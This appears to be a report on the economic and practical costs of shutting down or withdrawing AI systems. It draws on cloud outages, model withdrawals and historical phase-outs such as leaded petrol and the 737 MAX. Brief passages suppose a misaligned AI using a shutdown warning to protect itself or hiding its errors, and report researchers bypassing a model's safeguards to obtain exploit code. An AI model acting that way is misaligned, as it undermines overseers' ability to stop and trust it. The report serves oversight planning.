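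*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews economists' measures of how *exposed* jobs are to AI. These measures typically break each occupation into tasks and rate how well AI could do each one. By one measure, 5.5 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, against 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. But the ratings cover only what is technically feasible, not the laws, costs and habits that determine whether anyone uses AI for the task. A translator whose job is highly exposed may never use AI, in which case a shutdown would not affect her.

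A map of dependence would start from the tasks that AI does now, then ask who or what could take over each one, how much they could handle, and how soon harm would begin. For the imaginary hospital group, it might look like this:

| Task that AI does | Fallback | Share the fallback can handle | When harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | Remaining radiologists | 70 per cent | Within hours for emergencies |
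| Sorting waiting lists | Clerks with spreadsheets | 90 per cent | After several weeks |
| Checking prescriptions | Pharmacists | 40 per cent | The same day |

The map shows a wider gap in the pharmacy than in scans, though the hospital's managers might worry most about scans because that is their best-known use of AI. The map also shows where another pharmacist would help more than another radiologist.

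Such a map is only as reliable as the estimates in its third column. Managers may estimate that clerks can handle 90 per cent of the waiting lists, then find during a shutdown that they can handle far fewer, particularly if they are out of practice. The map will also miss some uses of AI that the hospital unknowingly bought as part of other software. Even a complete map of the hospital's own tasks won't cover those of its blood supplier.

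### A formula for the cost

A rough estimate of what a shutdown costs needs three quantities:

Cost = sum over each day of the shutdown of (*Y* × *s* × *f*)

*Y* is the value of the economy's daily output, *s* is the share of it that relies on the AI system, and *f* is the fraction of that share that people still lose after using workarounds. Adoption surveys provide some information about *s*, but the main measure of dependence is *f*, which usually falls over time as people adapt.

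Suppose an economy produces $10 billion a day and 20 per cent of that output relies on AI. If half of the AI-reliant output disappears when the AI stops, the economy loses $1 billion a day, or $7 billion in the first week. If the daily loss halves each week, the second week costs $3.5 billion and the third $1.75 billion. The total stays below $14 billion however long the shutdown lasts.

Half of that total falls in the first week, so switching a system off for seven days while investigators look into a suspicion would cost half as much as switching it off for good. The total depends as much on the speed of adaptation as on the initial loss. If the daily loss took 30 days to halve instead of seven, the total would approach $60 billion.

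The $14 billion estimate also assumes that people eventually manage as well without AI as they did with it. If 5% of the output that relied on AI never came back, the economy would keep losing $100 million a day, which would add another $14 billion after 140 days.

Real values for *s* and *f* are hard to find. Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg imply that the American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, or $90 billion a day. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI supports between 1 and 7 per cent of working hours. METR's result for its ten returning programmers suggests a value of 18 per cent for *f*, since people whose tasks take 18 per cent less time with AI would get 18 per cent less done without it in the same hours. Using 1 per cent for *s* and 18 per cent for *f* gives a loss of about $160 million a day. Using 7 per cent for *s* and one half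 for *f*, as in the earlier example, gives about $3 billion a day.

Those two answers differ by a factor of about twenty, and both rest on weak assumptions. Working hours are a crude measure of output, and programmers are not typical workers. Neither this range nor the $172 billion from the consumer survey is an adequate estimate of a shutdown's cost. The formula also omits the one-off expenses of a shutdown and measures some harms poorly, since a tumour found too late barely changes a hospital's output.

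### Bottlenecks and spare capacity

The formula assumes that the rest of the economy carries on as normal when the AI-reliant part shrinks, which can be badly wrong if other work has to wait for that part. Suppose the $10 billion economy is a single production line with five steps, each adding a fifth of the value, and AI does one of them. If that step loses half its capacity, the other four can process only half as much as before, and the economy loses $5 billion a day instead of $1 billion. A real economy has many production lines and ways round most obstacles, so the loss would rarely be that large. But even a step that adds little value can hold up everything after it. For example, if a hospital pharmacy can't release drugs without a check, losing the program that does the checks can delay operations, discharges and admissions.

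Software may be the most important bottleneck, because the software industry uses AI most heavily and nearly every other industry relies on its products. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 74 per cent of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 per cent in health care. A hospital that uses little AI could still suffer if its software supplier took longer to fix faults.

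Spare capacity reduces these losses. Firms can sell from inventory and have staff work longer hours, and much work can wait. If firms in the $10 billion economy later made up four-fifths of the output they lost in the first week, that week would cost $1.4 billion plus overtime, not $7 billion. People can also prioritize the most important work. A hospital that can read only 700 of its 1,000 daily scans will read the most urgent ones, so leaving the other 300 unread should do less harm than leaving 300 chosen at random.

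However, it is easy to count the same spare capacity several times. If one hospital loses its AI, it can hire temporary radiologists from an agency, so a test of its fallback might go well. If every hospital in the country lost its AI at once, they would all be competing for the same temporary radiologists.

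## What have large cloud and AI outages revealed?

An *outage* is an unplanned interruption of a service that people expect to return. It tests the estimates in a hospital's map of its dependence and can reveal links that the map left out, such as the companies that the hospital's suppliers rely on. An outage at one supplier tests all of its customers in this way at once. Three large failures in 2024 and 2025 are the best place to start because the companies responsible published detailed accounts of them, although the failures began in ordinary computing services rather than AI chatbots.

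### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and monitors it for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon's users a small file describing new attack techniques. The file was faulty, but a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let it through, and Windows computers crashed when they loaded it, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Even so, television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

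CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that came online later, but owners still had to repair machines already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Delta was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

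CrowdStrike let customers run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would discover any faults first. Some may have thought this protected them, but it applied only to the main program. Files like the faulty one went to older and newer versions alike, without a staged release. The faulty file crashed Falcon 7.11, which was almost five months old, and every later version.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

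Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of a program that updates AWS's internet addresses interfered with each other at its data centres in northern Virginia. One copy was running late and replaced the current addresses of a database service, DynamoDB, with an old set. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to restore them by hand.

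AWS engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours more, although servers that were already running stayed up. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on DynamoDB and had gradually lost track of the machines it managed. When the database came back, the system tried to register them all again and failed under the load. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they found one that worked.

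An AWS outage cut off users' access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The financial services Coinbase and Robinhood also reported problems, according to PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet*. AWS gave no estimate of what its customers lost.

Some of the links that failed would have been hard to find in advance. AWS's customer support site switched to its backup in another region as planned, but a component that looked up account details returned bad data and locked customers out for almost three hours. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, had trouble signing in from every region because a defect made the service send a request to Virginia first. A company that had deliberately kept its data out of Virginia could still have been affected.

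Afterwards, AWS switched off its address-updating automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, although it describes such automation as crucial. An operator can sometimes stop an important automatic system quickly once that system has clearly caused a failure.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file that feeds a machine-learning model for telling human visitors from automated ones. The software that routes traffic crashed because it could not handle a file that large (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages from 11:20 UTC. Traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

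Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's public status page, which ran outside its network, happened to go down at the same time. Most customers could not log in to the control panel where they manage their settings, because the login page relied on one of the failed Cloudflare services. This kept them from using the panel to route traffic around Cloudflare.

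People improvised workarounds during outages. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened accounts with new suppliers "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. Such workarounds reduce losses during an outage, but they can also create dependencies that managers don't know about.

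Cloudflare, like AWS, gave no loss figure. One of its planned remedies was to build more "global kill switches for features". With a suitable switch, its engineers might have turned off the bot scoring and kept the websites running. When an AI system cannot be separated from the service around it, stopping it disrupts the whole service, even if the AI contributes little.

In all three cases, customers kept losing time after engineers fixed the original fault. Any estimate of the cost of a one-day shutdown should therefore include the time it takes to restart everything.

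### When Claude and ChatGPT stop

AI services fail often but usually briefly. IsDown (2026), a site that tracks outages, counted 35 incidents affecting Anthropic's Claude in the 90 days to November 2026, with a median length of 36 minutes. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 98.82 per cent uptime for the Claude website over the previous 90 days, or about 25 hours of downtime.

Three of the year's larger Claude outages were:

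| Date (2026) | Duration | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 3 hours 58 minutes | Website, developer console, API, Claude Code, Claude for Government |
| 2 June | 5 hours 45 minutes | Website, developer console, API, Claude Code |
| 23 June | 85 minutes of elevated errors | Website, developer console, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork |

The March times come from Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), which shows that the trouble began with logging in and out. The API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude, seemed to be working at first, but more than an hour later Anthropic found that parts of it were failing too. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026) reproduces the official timeline for 2 June, and IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) does the same for 23 June. "Elevated errors" means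 that some requests failed, not necessarily all.

ChatGPT users in the United States filed about 68,000 outage reports on 2 December 2025, according to an analysis by network-testing company Ookla in ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The AWS failure produced more than 315,000 reports. These counts are a poor guide to how much anyone lost because they depend heavily on how many people use a service, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

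*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 that allows a better comparison of their length. It lists 175 disruptions to OpenAI's developer services that lasted between one and 24 hours, totalling 887 hours, and 303 to Anthropic's, totalling 838 hours. OpenAI's disruptions lasted about five hours on average and Anthropic's just under three.

### Losing a host or losing a model

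Amazon and Google also run Claude on their own cloud services, Bedrock and Vertex AI. In a statement quoted by TechRound, Anthropic said that the 2 June outage did not affect customers who used Claude through either service. *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026), a notice from the programming software maker Neural Inverse, told users that the company had moved all its traffic to Claude on Bedrock and that they should notice no disruption. This fits Anthropic's account, except that the time on the notice is three hours before Anthropic's stated start of the outage, possibly because of a time-zone error.

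Customers like Neural Inverse lost a host that day, but the model was still available elsewhere. This is reassuring about outages but much less so about shutdowns, because investigators who suspected Claude itself of being misaligned would have to make sure that Amazon and Google stopped running it too.

Competing AI services can also depend on the same cloud provider. The AWS failure interrupted ChatGPT and Perplexity on the same night, so a firm that kept one as a fallback for the other might have lost both. In Wu's registry, 27 per cent of the disruptions with a stated cause began with a cloud provider. But 95 per cent of the AI companies' status reports gave no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

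AI systems also depend on ordinary office software. In November 2026, Claude's tools for handling Microsoft email and calendars returned errors for more than 24 hours because Microsoft 365 had failed, according to Anthropic's status page. An assistant who used Claude to arrange meetings could have found it useless for that task even if Claude itself was working normally.

### What researchers have measured

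After the outage of 2 June, programmers joked online about having to write code again. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, took the jokes as a sign of a serious problem and warned that support bots and data processing stop when a model goes down, but it gave no measurements. The jokes are only anecdotal evidence, and the programmers who made them may simply have been waiting for the service to come back.

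Wu provides the best measurement so far of how outages affect coding. He studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records each new program's release and every trade it makes. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 66 per cent two days later, perhaps because the outage had also interrupted work at an earlier stage. Releases appeared to rebound the day after that, though the increase could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, with a margin of error from almost no loss to about 31 per cent.

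Programs already in service kept trading as usual. Their operators apparently rely on AI to build the programs but not to run them, so an outage delays improvements without stopping the business. But if a company's AI agents answer customers or approve payments, its service would stop as soon as the model did.

The 15 per cent figure already includes the effect of workarounds, including any switch to rival models. But Wu could not see which operators used which AI service, and writers of trading programs are an unusual group. A missing release may also have been a minor revision that nobody needed that week.

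Evidence on customer support is thinner but more encouraging. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, which suggests that they had learned from it. But those agents were still doing the job themselves, and a firm that had replaced them with a chatbot would have no agents to take over during an outage.

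ChatGPT outages also affect stock markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Small investors' trades had come to follow AI assessments of market sentiment, but this pattern faded during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025).

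These studies show that many investors use ChatGPT to decide what to trade, but not that anyone lost much when it stopped. An investor who puts off a purchase until the evening may lose nothing, and if AI leads many people to make the same trade, a pause could make the market safer. There are also few outages to learn from. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* identified just 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

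### From a short outage to a long shutdown

Outages understate the harm of a long shutdown because most work can wait a few hours. The imaginary hospital has enough radiologists to read only 700 of its 1,000 daily scans. If scans arrive evenly around the clock, a four-hour outage leaves about 50 waiting, and the AI can clear them the same day. If radiologists read the urgent scans first, the harm is close to zero. A 30-day shutdown is 180 times as long, but it would do far more than 180 times the harm, because 9,000 scans would be unread by the end.

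During most AI outages, users can switch to a rival model while the provider's engineers work to restore the service. Users would lose that option if every similar system were shut down, and engineers would not be working to restore a system that had been shut down for safety reasons.

However, outages do more harm than a planned shutdown would, because they come without warning. With a week's notice, the hospital could postpone routine scans, bring in extra radiologists and print the lists it needed. Engineers could stop the AI at one site at a time and restart it if patients were in danger. They would also leave other equipment working, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled whole computers.

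Frequent short outages may make a later shutdown less disruptive, because customers who have lost a service several times have good reason to arrange an alternative. But people prepare for the failures they have experienced, so a hospital that has been through ten one-hour outages may be ready to manage for an hour without the service but not for much longer.

An emergency shutdown of a system suspected of being misaligned could be worse than either an outage or a planned shutdown. It might come with as little warning as the AWS failure, particularly if investigators feared that the system would use any notice to protect itself. Nobody could promise the hospital a date when the system would be back.

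## What happened when AI models were deliberately withdrawn?

A *withdrawal* is a deliberate decision by a provider or government to take a product or model out of use. Withdrawals show whether people will accept an avoidable disruption, whereas during an outage everyone wants the service back as soon as possible. In several prominent cases since August 2025, people mostly accepted the disruption, but users nearly always had something similar to move to.

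In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez reports that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents of harm. He retained these from about 1,400 incidents that two language models classified. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, he attributes this to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

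The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the ban took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

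Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received, but either way customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). A White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company "for hours", according to a column on techyes.

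American users lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A provider that knows more about its customers can stop a system more selectively. In a safety emergency, for example, it might stop a suspect model everywhere except hospitals, which would get a few more hours to switch to their fallbacks.

Anthropic complied, although it disagreed with the decision and the legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department had not previously treated remote access to an AI model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also argued that the danger was small because less capable models it had tested, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

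The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the product slightly less convenient. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of restart, in which access returns gradually as evidence of safety comes in.

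### What customers said they lost

Two days after the withdrawal, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift its ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and had limited time before attackers made full use of similar AI. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent workarounds.

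Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, made the strongest claim of harm. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that AI moves so fast that a company can never make up the progress it loses while a model is unavailable. But courts generally want evidence of irreparable harm before they suspend a government order, so Legion had a reason to put its case strongly. Its competitors had also lost Fable 5, which should have limited how far it fell behind them.

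Other customers could keep working with an older model. The software company Cosmic arranged for its customers' automated work to move to Claude Opus 4.8 during the suspension. When Fable 5 came back, that work stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch, and Cosmic still recommended the older model for most tasks, according to its post *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*.

This was a weak test of dependence because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for a company to lay off staff or forget how it used to work. All of Anthropic's other models also kept running. Customers mostly lost an improvement they had just received and the plans they had made for it.

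The government was also worried about people misusing the model, not about the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.8 was an acceptable fallback because the suspected fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, not in a training method both models might share.

### GPT-4o and the cost of losing a companion

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been available for almost 15 months, and moved users to the newly released GPT-5 without warning. Many users objected. Some had fitted their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and others said they had lost a friend.

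The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He later wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it went ahead despite further protests. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also leaves out free users who would have chosen GPT-4o but no longer had access to it.

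The harms of shutting down a model include the distress it can cause users who are emotionally attached to it. A more capable replacement can make up for most other losses, but it may not relieve this distress. A programmer who loses one model can switch to another and may soon work just as fast, but someone who has confided in GPT-4o every evening for a year may miss its particular way of talking and find a more capable model unfamiliar.

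The total harm from this attachment may be small even when individuals suffer a lot. Suppose 500,000 people would each have wanted $500 a month to give up GPT-4o. Their combined loss would be $250 million a month, less than 2 per cent of the monthly value that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey implies for all AI tools in the United States. But people who feel they are losing a friend are much more likely to campaign than those losing a few minutes a day. Sourbut's suggestion that attachment could matter as much as money is therefore more plausible as a prediction about political pressure than as an estimate of total harm.

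Attachment to a model can also contribute to harm. Families suing OpenAI have alleged that GPT-4o encouraged delusions and suicide. If they are right, some of the people who would find a model's withdrawal most painful are also those who most need it withdrawn. A provider could make the withdrawal easier for them by giving notice, letting them keep their conversations and directing them to human support.

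OpenAI removed GPT-4o as part of a product upgrade, not because it had found a danger, so it could easily give way to protests in August. Its reversal therefore does not show that protests would overturn a safety decision.

### The Pentagon stops using Claude

The US military had relied on Claude for longer than anyone had relied on Fable 5, and for more serious work. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, and for a long time Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The military used it to summarise intelligence, including through Palantir's Maven software, which also helps to choose targets.

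Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he recognised the danger of this reliance after American forces raided Venezuela in January 2026. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the raid involved Anthropic's AI, a question Anthropic described as routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael worried the software might fail or refuse a request during the next operation, and told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative to it.

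The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, according to Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

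After declaring Claude a security risk, the Pentagon kept using it in its campaign in Iran while waiting for a replacement, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by the journalist Paige McNamee. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

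This looks like a case of dependence delaying a safety measure, but the officials may never have thought the danger was urgent. A federal judge in California later ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). If the judge was right, the case is weak evidence of how the military would treat a system it really feared, though it is better evidence of how long a large organisation needs to change suppliers.

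Installing a different model was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, but the military also had to rebuild what it had connected to Claude and put each replacement through security reviews. Maven included many prompts and sequences of tasks that its developers had built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

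Staff had to adjust too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, warned that they might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Even a move to a better system could therefore cause extra errors for a while. For example, radiologists who had learned that their old AI system tended to miss small fractures might keep checking for those when its replacement missed early tumours instead.

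On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that the military had finished moving Maven months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which expired on 2 September. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

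Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But that comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models, because the military's general AI platform did not let the official build agents or connect AI to an email inbox.

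Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several models, which has made it less dependent on any one provider but probably hasn't reduced its dependence on AI.

The courts have disagreed about the government's measures. On 27 August, the California judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the order to federal agencies and the wider restrictions on military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was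 considering further review.

### Waymo's cars leave the freeways

Authorities can also withdraw an AI system from one use and leave it running in others. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, from the state's freeways. It did so after three of the cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and a separate incident in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on city streets, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

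The disruption was limited. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and had opened them to the public only about a year earlier. Most passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver. Switching to human drivers would lead to more injuries if they crash more often than Waymo's cars, as the company maintains they do.

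A hospital could make a similar partial withdrawal if its AI made mistakes only when checking children's prescriptions. Pharmacists could check those while the AI checked the rest. But this works only when investigators know where the fault is. If the system might be hiding its errors, good results in other wards would not prove that it was safe to use in those wards.

It was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. The company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May and resumed freeway rides, but its cars again drove into construction zones. Because a partial withdrawal is less disruptive, a regulator can more easily repeat it when the first fix fails. The November restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

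### Notice, substitutes and staying power

The cases differ in how long people had used the system and how much time they had to prepare.

| Withdrawal | Length of use | Notice | Main substitutes | Who decided | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Hours at most for Anthropic, none for customers | Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models | US government, widened by Anthropic | Lifted after 18 days, with a new safeguard |
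| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Almost 15 months | None | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Reversed within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Newer versions of GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Over a year | Up to 180 days | Models from OpenAI and xAI | US government | Yes at the Pentagon, but a court blocked the wider ban |
| Waymo freeway rides, November 2026 | About a year | None reported | City streets and human drivers | California, widened by Waymo | In force in mid-November |

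The two attempts to retire GPT-4o are the easiest to compare because they involved the same company and model. OpenAI gave notice before the second attempt, and by then most users had moved to newer models whose tone they could adjust. The notice and the move to newer models both probably helped, but two attempts are too few to show which mattered more.

Long notice is also risky when the system may be dangerous. The Pentagon had six months to rebuild its software, but Claude stayed in service during that time. A hospital that suspected its AI of hiding fatal errors could not wait that long, so it would need to have a substitute ready in advance.

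## What do past phase-outs of harmful but essential products show?

The AI withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 came after at most about two years of use. Societies have relied on other harmful products for decades, so efforts to phase those out are a better guide to ending a long dependence. The cases differ in how visible the harm was, whether a substitute existed, who paid for the change and how long it took. An affordable substitute seems to have mattered more than certainty about the harm. Governments agreed to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, but they have made slow progress on fossil fuels, whose effects scientists have measured in detail.

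### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines instructions for pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but the FAA thought its instructions would contain the risk until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

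China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Airlines had 387 of the planes, less than 2 per cent of the world's airliners. They cancelled some flights and covered others with older aircraft, including earlier 737s, which lacked MCAS and so did not have the fault. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines. The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

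Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was about as easy as stopping an essential product can be. Two similar crashes within five months made the harm hard to dispute, airlines could use other planes, and a wealthy manufacturer bore much of the cost. Even so, the FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash. Boeing kept delivering the MAX between the crashes, so a grounding in November would have affected fewer planes than the one in March.

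### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the early 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking (burning fuel unevenly), which allowed more powerful engines. In 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive had convulsions and died. Its producers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. The committee wanted the government to keep studying the risks as more people used leaded petrol. Instead, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research for the next four decades.

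The workers' deaths were obvious, but the harm to the public was hard to see. Exhaust fumes gave everyone a small dose of lead, and no parent could tell that a particular child would have been cleverer without it. A substitute existed all along. Engineers at General Motors knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, but refiners needed far more of it than lead to get the same effect, and nobody could make much money from a patent on ordinary alcohol.

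Catalytic converters gave carmakers, a powerful industry, a reason to want lead removed from petrol. Most new American cars had converters from 1975 to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them, so the cars needed unleaded petrol. The United States reduced the permitted amount of lead in stages and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP's partnership of governments and companies gave technical help and invested in refinery upgrades, but faced resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. A speaker quoted by Nature World News (2021) said the campaign also had to overcome worries about the price of unleaded fuel. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded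 petrol in 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

UNEP cites estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. Down To Earth explains that the money figure extrapolates American benefits to the whole world, so it could be far off. Even a tenth of that would probably be an excellent return on new refinery equipment. The delay therefore cost society far more than the switch did, but the companies that would have had to pay for the switch did not bear most of the cost of delay.

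Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel because some of their engines need its high octane rating. The United States aims to phase it out by the end of 2030.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled whether CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic loss.

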